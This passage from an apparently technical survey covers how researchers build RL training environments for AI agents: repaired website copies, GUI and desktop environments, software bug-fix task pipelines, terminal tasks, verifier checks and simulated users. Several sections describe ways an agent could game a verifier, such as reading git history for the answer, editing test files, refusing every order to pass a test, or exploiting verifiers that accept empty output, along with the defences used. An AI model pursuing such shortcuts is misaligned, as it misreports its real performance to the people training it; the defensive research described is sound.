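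The pages of one site looked plausible, but no agent could have passed its task, which was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The price was $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart in the database, and the cart page was missing. No button could set the order's status to "placed", which the verifier required.

To repair the sites, Zhang and colleagues combined ordinary code checks with four GPT-4 reviewers that looked for missing page elements, implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that no sequence of clicks could complete. The pipeline fixed the most consequential faults first and rechecked whatever each fix affected. This took about 18 minutes per site and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. Code checks alone reached 53.2%, since a site whose links all work can still lack a button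 for placing an order.

The search for feasible sequences also guided the repairs, so it could have overstated the share of feasible tasks. However, a separately written search found that 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks were feasible, and the researchers judged 91.7% feasible when they replayed 240 tasks by hand.

They then used PPO to train a very small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three outside benchmarks. The scores are percentages:

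| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The last row also adds a reward for partial progress, such as putting the right product in the cart. This reward accounts for 4 to 7 points on each benchmark. On WebArena, the 2.3-point difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so the evidence for repair comes from the other two benchmarks.

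Repairing the sites also made the agent's failures more useful for training. Most failures on the raw sites came from impossible tasks or faulty database updates, but after repair most came from the agent's own mistakes, such as clicking the wrong element or skipping a step, which training can correct.

To find the most harmful faults, Zhang and colleagues put them back into repaired sites one type at a time and retrained the policy. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms did the most harm. Bad content, such as placeholder text, was the most common fault in the raw sites but often did little harm.

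Impossible tasks probably did harm here because of PPO's predicted score. If nothing on the page shows that a task is impossible, the prediction is too high, and the update makes even the correct steps less likely. Under GRPO, such tasks would only have wasted computing time.

### Repairing the site after each run

Pandya and colleagues treat repair as part of the training loop. Their system, Echoverse, has ten full applications, including an email program, a bank and a lodging site. Each imitates a class of software rather than a particular product. The applications hold far more data than most generated environments. The smallest has about 1,800 database rows and the largest, a forum, has 4 million, while environments in Agent World Model average 129 records.

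A team of AI agents builds each application from a list of things users should be able to do in it. The agents turn the list into testable claims and repair the application until at least 95% of the claims hold. They then generate tasks and take the expected answers or database changes from the application's database. Each attempt at a task runs on its own copy of that database.

After every graded run, the agents sort the failures. If the application, the task or the verifier was at fault, they repair it before anyone trains on the result. The remaining failures show what the trained model still can't do. A repair may reword a task but may not reduce what it requires, since otherwise the pipeline could raise its pass rate by weakening the tasks.

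These runs uncovered faults that a human tester could easily miss. On the lodging site, the agents couldn't operate the control that sets the number of guests, so their bookings silently kept the default. Fixing the control raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. On the forum, the agents solved none of one set of 37 tasks at first, but 36 after interface fixes and faster page loading. In the chat program, the verifier no longer matched the data, and realigning it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

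Two rounds of repair on the lodging site raised the score of the model trained there from 16.2% to 38.5%, but this overstates how much the model improved because the test changed along with the site. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that each score was measured on a different version of the site, and argue that this design cannot separate the effects of the site, tasks and verifier.

They also tested whether detailed copies are worth the effort. For two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face, they trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks whose early steps affected later ones. Training on the short tasks lowered the score on Allrecipes from 80% to 75% and left Hugging Face at 48%. Training on the linked tasks raised the scores to 85% and 65%. With only a few dozen tasks per site, the drop on Allrecipes could amount to one or two tasks, but the gain on Hugging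 Face is harder to attribute to chance.

### Narrow worlds for a single weakness

An agent may find the right hotel but get stuck choosing dates on the calendar. Another complete booking site would give it only one more calendar to practise on, so Pandya and colleagues built a world containing only date pickers. It has six kinds of picker on 100 generated pages, in settings from medicine to travel. In some tasks, the agent must first work out the date, such as the last Thursday of January 2026. A second world contains only search filters, with 20 kinds on 200 pages.

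The tests included kinds of control that never appeared in training, such as scroll wheels and calendars coloured by density. The untrained model had seen just enough examples to learn the format for browser actions. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on dates | Trained on filters | Trained on both | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar kinds | 60.0 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 83.5 | 89.8 |
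| Date pickers, new kinds | 34.0 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 94.7 |
| Filters, familiar kinds | 76.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Filters, new kinds | 62.8 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

The practice clearly carried over to new controls, but the table is weaker evidence that targeting a particular weakness helps. Training on filters raised the score on new date pickers by 16.7 points, almost as much as the 20 points from training on date pickers. Much of what the model learned was probably a general skill, such as checking whether a click had worked. Targeted practice made a bigger difference on the familiar kinds of date picker.

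SFT on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average score across all twelve worlds from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%. RL in five of the worlds then raised the smaller model's score on 125 held-out tasks in those worlds from 58.8% to 68.0%.

The gains on live websites were much smaller. With the hosted browser, the SFT model rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web (another name for Mind2Web-Online). Pandya and colleagues expected this, because those benchmarks mostly involve reading public pages, while their worlds train agents to change data behind a login. The benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of what Echoverse was built for, and its main benefit remains untested outside generated applications.

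### What screenshots and clicks change

An agent with tools can order the mug in one call, `create_order(17, 1, 2)`. An agent that works from the screen, as ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 does, has to find the button in an image, click its coordinates and check the next screenshot to see whether anything happened. Recorded bookings on Echoverse's lodging site averaged 34 actions.

Agents also need to locate the right button on the screen. Zhang and colleagues avoided this step by giving their agent a list of the page's elements, so it could never click on empty space. *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to locate buttons and other targets from images. The team arranged real desktop programs in varied layouts with overlapping windows and recorded 1.2 million annotated views of the screen. Training on these views raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at locating targets by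 11.5 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 10.1 points on OSWorld-G, both outside benchmarks.

Desktop programs don't need copying, because they can run on a virtual machine with a virtual display. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the benchmark OSWorld runs many such machines in parallel and checks files and other results directly. Often, though, success is visible only on the screen. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) uses a vision model to judge the final screenshot and corrects the reward for the model's expected errors.

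*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 desktop programs with 94 imitation web apps. Each web app has an interface for loading, reading and resetting its state, so the same email app can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

Screenshots also take up much of the model's limited context, so the training format keeps recent ones and replaces older ones with short placeholders. During RL, the model learned to save steps by sending several actions at once, such as clicking File, Export and PDF. Attempts became 33% to 45% shorter. Wang, Lu and colleagues think this happened because attempts that ran out of steps received less reward. The model sent actions one at a time when it needed to see the result first, for example when a dialog box might appear.

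Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites were not among the training apps, the gains were only 3.7 and 2.0 points. The larger runs used a single random seed. The imitation apps leave out network delays, rate limits and rare server failures, so an agent trained in them gets no practice with slow-loading pages.

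It is unclear whether adding sites or adding attempts helps more. In Echoverse, increasing the number of recorded attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 barely changed the WebVoyager score on live sites, while adding worlds kept raising it. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that going from 10 to 80 apps with the same amount of data helped modestly, and that doubling the data to 6,000 attempts helped more. The results may be compatible, since Echoverse's gains from more attempts levelled off at about that number.

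### What copies cost and who sells them

Startups hire developers overseas to imitate sites such as DoorDash and sell the copies to AI companies. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them and can reuse them for later models. At that price, they would cost at least $4 million in total. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

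In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Examples include Fleet, Habitat and DeepTune. Established suppliers of training data, such as Surge and Mercor, sell environments too, and AI companies increasingly build their own.

Newer companies are copying whole workplaces. Bespoke Labs, which has raised $40 million, simulates firms, including their code, support tickets and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

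A high price may partly pay for testing, since writing a copy has become cheap. VeriEnv's copies cost $3.60 per site. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy copies saw good reasons to use copies in general, but said that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let an AI write it with little checking.

But faulty copies are expensive to train on. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, that RL uses about $2,400 of computing per task. If half of a site's 50 tasks were impossible, as on Zhang and colleagues' raw sites, training would waste about $60,000 of computing, three times the price of a $20,000 copy.

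## Turning software projects into training environments

Copying a website takes a lot of work because developers have to build the copy and then find its faults. Software projects save them much of that work. An open-source *repository* holds a program's code and a record of every change to it, and usually also automated tests that the project's programmers wrote to catch mistakes. A developer can restore a past version, install it in a container (a sealed, disposable set of files and programs), let an agent edit the code, and run the tests to score the result.

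Repositories also record the problems users report, called *issues*, and the changes programmers propose in response, called *pull requests*. If a pull request fixes an issue and adds a test, the issue can serve as the instruction, the old code as the starting state, the test as the verifier and the fix as the oracle solution. Few other kinds of work leave such complete records, which is why software was among the first to get large collections of training environments.

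### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose the mug shop is an open-source project, and a user reports that it accepts orders for −3 mugs. A programmer adds two lines to `create_order`, along with a test that tries to order −3 mugs:

```
    if quantity < 1:
        return {"error": "invalid quantity"}
```

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe a pipeline that would turn this fix into a task as follows:

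1. Choose the commit (a saved version of the code). The pipeline finds a pull request that resolves an issue and changes the tests. It separates the fix from the new test and goes back to the version before both.
2. Build the container. An agent installs the shop and the software it depends on, reads the error messages, and tries again until the tests run. The pipeline saves the result as a Docker image, a frozen container that needs no further downloads.
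3. Run all the project's tests with the new test added but the two-line fix left out.
4. Add the fix and run all the tests again.
5. Repeat the runs three times and drop the task if any result changes, since a test that fails at random would also reward the agent at random.

For the shop, the results might look like this:

| Test | Without the fix | With the fix | Use in the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
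| An order for −3 mugs returns an error | Fails | Passes | Must change from failing to passing |
| An order for one mug lowers the stock by one | Passes | Passes | Must keep passing |
| An order for a sold-out mug returns an error | Passes | Passes | Must keep passing |

Researchers call the first kind of test *fail-to-pass* and the second kind *pass-to-pass*. An agent could satisfy the first test by making the shop refuse every order, but the second test would then fail. The verifier therefore accepts an attempt only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still does.

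The answer also has to be hidden from the agent. Git, which records a project's changes, may still hold the later commit that contains it, and an agent with a command line could look it up. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, delete the entire history and start a new one with a single commit. This also removes the older commits, which a programmer might have consulted. Before scoring, the researchers restore the original test files so that the agent gains nothing by editing them.

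The instruction can also leak the answer. Badertdinov and colleagues collected about 120,000 more tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, and had a model write the instructions. Of the 509 model-written instructions they checked, 23% gave away some detail of the implementation, but only 2.4% gave away the solution itself.

Deleting files from a training environment does not stop a model from using solutions it has already memorised. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, after finding that leading models could reproduce the fixes from memory.

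### Real fixes are plentiful until someone tries to run them

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first training environment of this kind built from real issues. The environment had 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, took about 200 hours of human work, and filled 6 terabytes. Supervised fine-tuning on 491 successful attempts by stronger models raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

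Models have since passed that score. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four lightweight models on the same benchmark, and three of them solved more than 90% of its tasks. Researchers have largely moved on to harder tests such as SWE-bench Pro.

The next collections needed less human work. *R2E-Gym* (2025) built more than 8,000 tasks from commits, so it didn't need a human-written issue for each one. Models wrote the missing instructions and tests. The first version of *SWE-rebench* automated the search for real issues and found over 21,000 Python tasks.

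SWE-rebench V2 extends this to 20 programming languages, and its figures show where candidates drop out:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All those collected | 29,511,758 |
| Change the tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also resolve an issue | 805,598 |
| Come from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Run, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Have a clear enough issue | 33,049 |
| Give the same results in three runs | 32,079 |

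About one pull request in 920 became a task. The largest loss among suitable candidates came from failures to get old software running. The installation agent succeeded in only about 20% of repositories. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, the best version's success rate rose from 27% with one try to 63% with ten. Badertdinov and colleagues allowed only one try per repository to keep the cost down. The model calls for installation cost about $1,900 in total, and building the containers took 26,400 hours of computing.

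Many of the surviving tasks are still flawed. On a sample of 300, the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 25% on the first try. Some tests require a name or detail that is not in the issue. If the shop's test checked for the exact words "invalid quantity", a correct fix that returned "quantity must be positive" would fail. Badertdinov and colleagues label such tasks and supply the names of the functions that the tests use. They did not train an agent with RL on the collection, so the evidence for its training value is indirect.

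### Breaking working code

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of work by installing a working project once and then breaking it in hundreds of ways. It keeps each change that makes at least one test fail, and a model then writes the issue. All tasks from a repository share a container, so 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories take up only 295 gigabytes. Making the collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

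To compare four ways of making bugs, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B model by SFT on up to 507 successful attempts from each:

| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code by fixed rules | 40.2% | Almost nothing | 8.6% |
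| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

The last three scores are within each other's margins of error. Asking the model directly for a bug gave the most usable candidates but the worst training data, perhaps because the edits were so small. The median edit was three lines, compared with 24 for rewritten functions. *SWE-Hub* (2026) also warns that trivial changes, such as flipping a comparison, teach little. Its bug-writing agent instead creates faults whose symptoms appear in a different part of the program from the cause.

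Chen and colleagues trained a 9B model to write bugs by showing it 13,407 real fixes in reverse. In the better of their two versions, the model describes the bug in words, and a second model makes the edit without being told that the change will break anything. Three engineers compared these bugs with real ones from the same projects and, in 61% of pairs, judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, that figure would be about 50%, so the generated bugs may look more typical than real bugs do.

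The bugs were also harder. The four lightweight models solved 17% to 37% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. But unclear issues and overly narrow tests also lower scores, so low scores alone do not show that an agent would learn more from these bugs.

### Models that write their own bugs

The model that writes the bugs can also be the one being trained. Wei and colleagues trained one 32B model in two roles. In the first, it works out how to run a project's tests, breaks the code, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the second, it gets the removed checks as its instruction and has to make them pass. An automatic step restores each changed file in turn and rejects the bug if any file's restoration fixes nothing.

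If the repairer succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for a valid bug is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

and an invalid bug gets −1. A bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts thus earns 0.775, while one it repairs seven times earns −0.575. This careful scale turned out to matter little. A reward that checked only whether the bug was valid worked almost as well, possibly because one noisy number reveals little about what makes a bug hard.

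Self-play raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of RL on human-written issues and tests in the same containers, even though the self-play model was never trained on written issues. The results also depended on the kind of bug. Simply asking the model for bugs produced one-line changes and the worst results, while deleting large pieces of code and undoing old changes worked best.

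*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most self-made bugs gave the model nothing to learn from. The model tried to fix each of 63 bugs four times, failing every time on 47 and succeeding every time on three. GRPO could use only the other 13, where results were mixed. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. Liang and colleagues train the student with SFT on the teacher's repairs for bugs the teacher solves reliably, then with RL on bugs the student now sometimes solves.

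Starting from 101 real issues, they compared this with self-play alone and with imitation of the teacher on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks. The scores are percentages:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play alone | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Imitating the teacher | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |

On bug fixing, the method's lead over imitation is no larger than the variation between test runs. Better evidence for the method comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that were not in the training data, where imitation made the model worse overall. Self-play alone improved the model much less than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which started from a model with no earlier RL and used different projects.

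In all these methods, an issue or a test shows the agent what is broken. *SWE-sweep* (2026) removes that help. Its benchmark has 4,068 bugs in 100 repositories, and the agent must find and fix as many as it can without reports. The results show a substantial gap between fixing reported problems and maintaining software unaided.

### Terminal tasks without a repository

Many command-line tasks, such as summarising log files or setting up a database, have no past fix to start from. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) have a model write a request and a hidden description of the correct result. The model then builds a container, checks that the necessary files are there, and writes the final tests, which must fail before the agent begins.

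There is no human fix to prove that a task can be solved, so the pipeline has OpenAI's o3 try each task 16 times and drops the task if every try fails. This removes about half the candidates, leaving 3,255 tasks, and limits the collection to tasks that o3 can solve. There is also no older test suite to catch damage elsewhere on the system.

RL on this collection raised Qwen2.5-7B from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out generated tasks, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of about one task out of 89. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters went from 1.1% to 6.7%, or about five more tasks. Before RL, it was trained with SFT on 15,000 recordings from OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that collects terminal tasks and attempts at them. Gandhi and colleagues report that the project's early RL tasks, which came from human-written requests and shell commands, brought no gain on Terminal-Bench.

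Newer collections are larger. *SETA* (2026) converts existing material into more than 4,500 terminal environments and creates harder or more varied versions of them. TMax has about 15,000, though a filter in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) flagged problems in more than 60% of them.

### Coding puzzles played through tools

*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses programming puzzles to train agents that call tools instead of writing code. One puzzle asks for the number closest to 8 in the sorted list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20. A programmer would write a short search function. In CodeGym, the agent sees only the target and the length of the list, and has one tool to look up a number by position and another to submit an answer. It might look up the third number (9), then the first (2), then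 the second (5), and submit 9.

A model splits the puzzle's known solution into such tools. It then writes up to ten programs that try to solve the puzzle using only those tools. The pipeline keeps the environment if at least one program gives the right answer on every test input. Each input becomes a separate task with different hidden data. The tasks Du and colleagues keep are longer than this example, with at least four tools and 10 to 256 calls.

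RL on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-32B from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test with no puzzles. Its average over six outside benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 49.6%. Du and colleagues conclude that SFT transfers much less well to other tasks, but their figures support this only for SFT on the solution programs, which lowered the average to 41.3%. SFT on 10,000 recordings of a stronger model raised the average to 47.9%, while RL used roughly 400,000 attempts.

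The four sources differ most in how many candidates survive and in what the filter checks:

| Source | Collection | Tasks | Filter | Reported gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fixes | SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 5.5% of suitable candidates survive | No training run |
| Inserted bugs | SWE-smith | 50,137 | 50.1% break a test | 33.4 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| Written from scratch | Endless Terminals | 3,255 | About half are solvable by o3 | Up to 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
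| Rewritten puzzles | CodeGym | Over 80,000 | A 32B model solves each in at most one of four tries | 7.3 points on average over six benchmarks |

The gains come from different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which source is best. Yang and colleagues compared sources more fairly by using the same model and amount of data for each. They found that undoing real changes worked no better than altering code by fixed rules, which suggests that a task doesn't have to come from a real fix to be useful.

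### Training inside the product

Cursor wanted to train its model, Composer 2, under the conditions in which customers would use it, so before any retraining on real users, it ran RL in simulated Cursor sessions. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches the code and the web with tools equivalent to those in the product. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a separate copy of its server software for training.

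Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine, which Cursor can save or duplicate, memory included, partway through. A gateway restricts internet access. The simulation deliberately differs from the product in a few ways. For instance, some tools reject careless arguments that the product would accept, so that the model learns to call tools precisely.

Cursor also built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the request is much shorter and vaguer. Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5. In Cursor's own set-up, the two scored as follows, in percent:

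| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Kimi's developers report 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual with their own set-up, which would shrink Composer 2's lead there to 0.7 points. Part of Composer 2's gain may therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful to Cursor's customers but is weaker evidence of better programming in general.

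*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) tests the effect of familiarity more directly. Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University trained one model on 8,000 attempts recorded in Claude Code and another on 8,000 recorded in OpenClaw. Both programs give a model tools and instructions. On a test run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second scored 16.1. On a different test, run in OpenClaw, the second model scored 6.2 points higher than the first.

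### Longer tasks in office and engineering work

WorkForge, a system from the same researchers, extends the repository idea to other professions. The files in an accountant's or engineer's folder depend on one another, as they do in a repository. But the folder has no tests, so WorkForge has to produce the verifier as well as the task.

Experts first describe how they work. For example, a teacher might describe comparing students' answers with a standard answer, grouping the mistakes, and writing explanations. An agent then finds suitable real files on the web, and the system records facts about them that it can check later. It uses these facts to write the instruction, a hidden solution plan, and the verifier. Code checks exact values, and an LLM judge scores the parts that have no single right answer.

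This produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields, including finance, healthcare and software. The average folder holds 42 files, and the average attempt takes 32 steps. When a model generated the files for the same workflows, the folders held less than a fifth as many, so the agent had far less to search.

SFT on the recorded attempts raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so any good training data would probably have produced some of that gain. Qwen3.5-27B, which already had agent training, rose only from 79.4 to 82.4.

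Training on recordings of longer attempts also helped. With 1,000 recordings in each group, models trained on attempts of 41 to 60 turns scored 4 to 5 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on attempts of at most 20 turns. But longer recordings also contain more text to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer tasks and how much from more data.

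## Generating tasks that are solvable and hard enough

A bug fix from a real project proves that the task can be done, but a purchase in a simulated shop has no existing solution, so the generator has to write one along with the task. It then has to test whether the task is too easy, too hard or impossible.

### Four parts and two checks

Szot and colleagues have a language model write a task's instruction, verifier, starting database and oracle solution, in that order. The model gets a small random selection of things the app can do, such as placing an order, along with the instructions it has already written, so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each instruction asks for an action in one or two sentences. The model then writes the verifier from the instruction and the app's code, before any data exist. Next, it fills the database with the records the task needs and some distractions. Last,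 it writes the oracle solution, which can use the records' identifiers without looking them up.

The pipeline keeps a task only if it passes two checks:

$$v(\mathrm{Db}^0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(\mathrm{Exec}(\pi^*, \mathrm{Db}^0)) = 1$$

Here $v$ is the verifier, $\mathrm{Db}^0$ is the starting database, $\pi^*$ is the oracle solution, and $\mathrm{Exec}(\pi^*, \mathrm{Db}^0)$ is the database after the oracle solution runs. The verifier must reject the shop's starting database and accept the database after the oracle solution makes its purchase.

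For "buy a red mug", the oracle solution is one line, `create_order(17, 1, 2)`. Before it runs, the orders table contains only the order for the delivered teapot, so the verifier should return 0. After it runs, the table also contains order 301, for one red mug to 12 Harbour Road, so the verifier should return 1.

Even human-made benchmarks have failed the first check. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites the airline tasks of τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of them because the verifier accepts empty responses. The second check catches a product that is out of stock, a tool that crashes, or a verifier that reads the wrong table. *FACET* (2026) uses both checks for command-line tasks and also requires that the environment builds and the reference solution runs.

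### What the two checks miss

The verifier is tested on only two databases, so it can be badly wrong about all the others. The table shows three carelessly written verifiers for the mug task. The first accepts any new order, and the second accepts any new order for a red mug. The third reads the log of tool calls and accepts only the call the oracle made.

| What happened | Correct verdict | Any new order | Any red mug | Oracle's call only |
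|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The oracle bought the mug | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| An agent searched, then bought the mug | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| An agent bought a teapot | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| An agent bought five red mugs | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| An agent sent the mug to the old address | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |

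All three verifiers pass because they get the first two rows right. RL with the first verifier would reward buying a teapot. The third would reject every agent that searched for the mug before ordering it, even though searching is the only way to learn the product number.

*VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well models write verifiers, reports a case of the third kind of mistake. In a verifier for a banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a permitted read-only query off the list of allowed tools, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. To catch such faults, *VerifierBench* tests each verifier on additional outcomes. Wrong outcomes expose a verifier that accepts everything, correct ones expose a verifier that rejects everything, and valid alternatives expose one that accepts only the reference solution.

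The oracle can also complete tasks that an agent can't, because it has inside knowledge. If the shop's search function returned nothing, the oracle could still buy product 17, but an agent could not find it. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an independent model attempt each task using only the public tools, and keeps only the tasks that model completes. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) runs an oracle solution first, then has a second agent write its own solution and check the tools, data and verifier against the instruction. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has several different agents attempt each task, which also gives a first measure of difficulty.

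An independent solver may also fail because the task is hard. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates difficult benchmark tasks, gives its checking agent the full list of correct tool calls as hints, so a failure points to a fault in the task. But the hints also give the agent some of the oracle's inside knowledge, so this check is better at finding contradictions than at finding tasks that require information no agent could discover.

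Rana and Ivanov try to prevent these contradictions, which they attribute to "artifact drift", where separately written instructions, environments, solutions and verifiers end up describing slightly different tasks. Their system starts from one specification, a set of business rules plus a cost to minimise. A solver computes the lowest-cost valid solution, and a program derives all four parts from the result. All 300 of their tasks pass both checks. The system also flags any attempt that satisfies the rules at a lower cost than the supposed optimum, since that would reveal a mistake in the specification or the verifier. A wrong business rule would still pass both checks, because all four parts would contain it.

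### More data, same instruction

A generator can make the mug task harder without changing the instruction, for example by adding a red cup, a discontinued red mug and a dozen old orders. Szot and colleagues tell the model that these extra records must not satisfy the verifier at the start or break the oracle solution. When they trained on many tasks, the largest amount of distracting data gave clearly better results than little or none. They measured this on AppWorld and on generated apps kept out of training, as part of a wider study of how to divide a budget between apps, tasks and data.

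To isolate the effect of data size, Li, He and colleagues build each task at four scales, doubling the database rows each time and adding files, while keeping the instruction, tools and verifier the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro made eight attempts at each task. When it called tools one at a time, it solved 95% of the tasks at least once at the smallest scale and 42% at the largest. When it wrote programs that called the tools and kept the results in variables, it solved more than 90% at every scale. A bigger database is therefore much harder for an agent that has to read every record than for one that can write a loop to process them.

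Training at all four scales also seems to help. On LOCA-bench, a test with increasingly large environments, the program-writing 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% after training at all four scales, compared with 23.7% after training at the smallest scale alone. The benchmark measures almost exactly what the model practises at the larger scales, so this result is little evidence of improvement on other kinds of difficulty.

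Luo and colleagues go further and make some tasks impossible on purpose. They change a working environment so that the same request can no longer succeed, and check that there is no other way to fulfill it. The agent should then stop. In the mug shop, the generator could set the stock of red mugs to zero and reward the agent for reporting this instead of buying the blue one. Each impossible task is paired with a solvable version, so an agent cannot score well by always giving up.

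Luo and colleagues used such pairs to improve the prompts, tools and control code around a model without retraining it. On 60 held-out pairs, the agent correctly stopped on 83.3% of the impossible tasks, up from 61.7%. It also completed 76.7% of the solvable tasks, up from 68.3%, though that is a difference of only five tasks.

### Details that only the user knows

An instruction that contains every detail often reveals the steps too. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* that a model then acts nearly the same way in every attempt, so RL has few differences to learn from. Their system, SynthAgent, moves the details from the instruction to a *simulated user*, a language model that answers the agent's questions.

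In one example, the agent is told only that a checkout service is returning errors again. The simulated user reveals only when asked that a new version has just gone live and that the server ran out of memory. Another language model imitates the tools. It keeps a list of earlier calls and replies for each task, so that a repeated call gets the same reply in a later attempt.

Each task also has forbidden actions, such as restarting the system during a database repair. An LLM judge gives no reward if the agent takes one. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the fraction of subgoals the agent reached and the fraction of necessary questions it asked.

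The second share matters because an agent can succeed by guessing. If the instruction were only "buy me a mug" and both colours were in stock, an agent that never asked about the colour would still pick the right one about half the time. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains computer-use agents, addresses this by excluding from its SFT data attempts in which the agent should have consulted the user but went ahead without approval.

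Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 tasks and trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, adding about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. They then repeated the training without hiding any information. The scores are percentages:

| Training | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | τ²-bench retail | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
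| With tool tasks, nothing hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks, details hidden | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Without hidden details, adding thousands of tool tasks barely improved on training with the mathematics and search problems alone. With hidden details, the biggest gains came on τ²-bench, where the agent has to talk to a simulated customer, and the gain on BFCL was much smaller. So the benefit probably comes largely from practice in holding a conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing information from that of the conversation itself, because the third row removes both.

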